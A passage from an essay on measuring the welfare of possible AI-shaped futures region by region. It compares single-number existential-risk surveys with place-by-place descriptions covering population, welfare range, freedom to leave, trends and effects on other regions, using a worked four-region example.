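One number is suitable for extinction, because if everyone is dead there are no regional differences to report. For other futures, surveys need to distinguish a mixed world from a gamble on a shared fate. Asking what share of humanity will live in misery isn't enough. Compare the researcher who is certain of the four-region world with a colleague who expects everyone to live as in D with 10 per cent probability, and otherwise expects nobody to:

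| Question | Certain of a mixed world | Expects a shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of people living as in D | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that anyone lives as in D | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that everyone lives as in D | 0% | 10% |

Only the last two questions separate them. Answers to such questions would still be noisy. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how governments behave, so a survey about regions should include people who do.

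The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to asking about places. Experts and skilled forecasters estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25 per cent chance of at least four. A count like this can describe a mixed world, but it gives Canada the same weight as India and leaves out every smaller economy.

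The same survey covered catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. That excludes misery that kills nobody, however many people suffer it. D has exactly a tenth of the world's population, so even the death of everyone there would not exceed that threshold.

### What to record about each place

A place-by-place description keeps the information that a single answer throws away. For each region it should include at least:

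- **Population.** Anyone who counts people needs this, and so does anyone who wants to check whether a terrible region holds a thousand people or a billion.
- **The range of welfare.** An average of 20 in C could mean that everyone lives at 20, or that half live at 60 and half at −20. The share of people below zero is especially important for those who think happiness elsewhere can't make up for misery.
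- **Freedom to leave.** This should cover whether people can afford to go and whether any decent region would admit them, as well as what the law allows.
- **The trend.** A bad region that is improving differs from one whose rulers have just made their power permanent.
- **Effects on other regions.** These include trade, pollution, threats, refugees and control over AI systems that other regions depend on.

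The last two entries can change a comparison even when today's welfare figures are identical. Suppose that in one version of the four-region world, D's regime is weakening and the next generation there will live at zero. In another version, the regime is secure and sells its surveillance systems to the government of C, where the next generation will live at 10 instead of 20. Nothing else changes. Both versions total 360 billion points now, but the next generation's total will be 400 billion in the first and 310 billion in the second. If that generation is compared with a world where everyone lives at 35, the generalized Lorenz curves still cross in the first version, so the rules that meet the three conditions don't all agree. In the second version, the next generation's curve is lower at every point, so all of those rules rank it below the world where everyone lives at 35.

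A description can mislead because of where it draws borders, as the place average did when C annexed D. The billion people at −40 would still be visible if the description reported the full range of welfare, or if it listed cities, minorities or people whose citizenship gives them different access to AI separately.

The regions that matter most may also be the hardest to describe, since a regime that stops people from leaving will probably keep researchers out. The welfare entry for D might then have to be a range, from −70 to −10. The four-region world's total would lie between 330 and 390 billion points, and even someone fully committed to the total view couldn't tell whether it was better than the uniform world.
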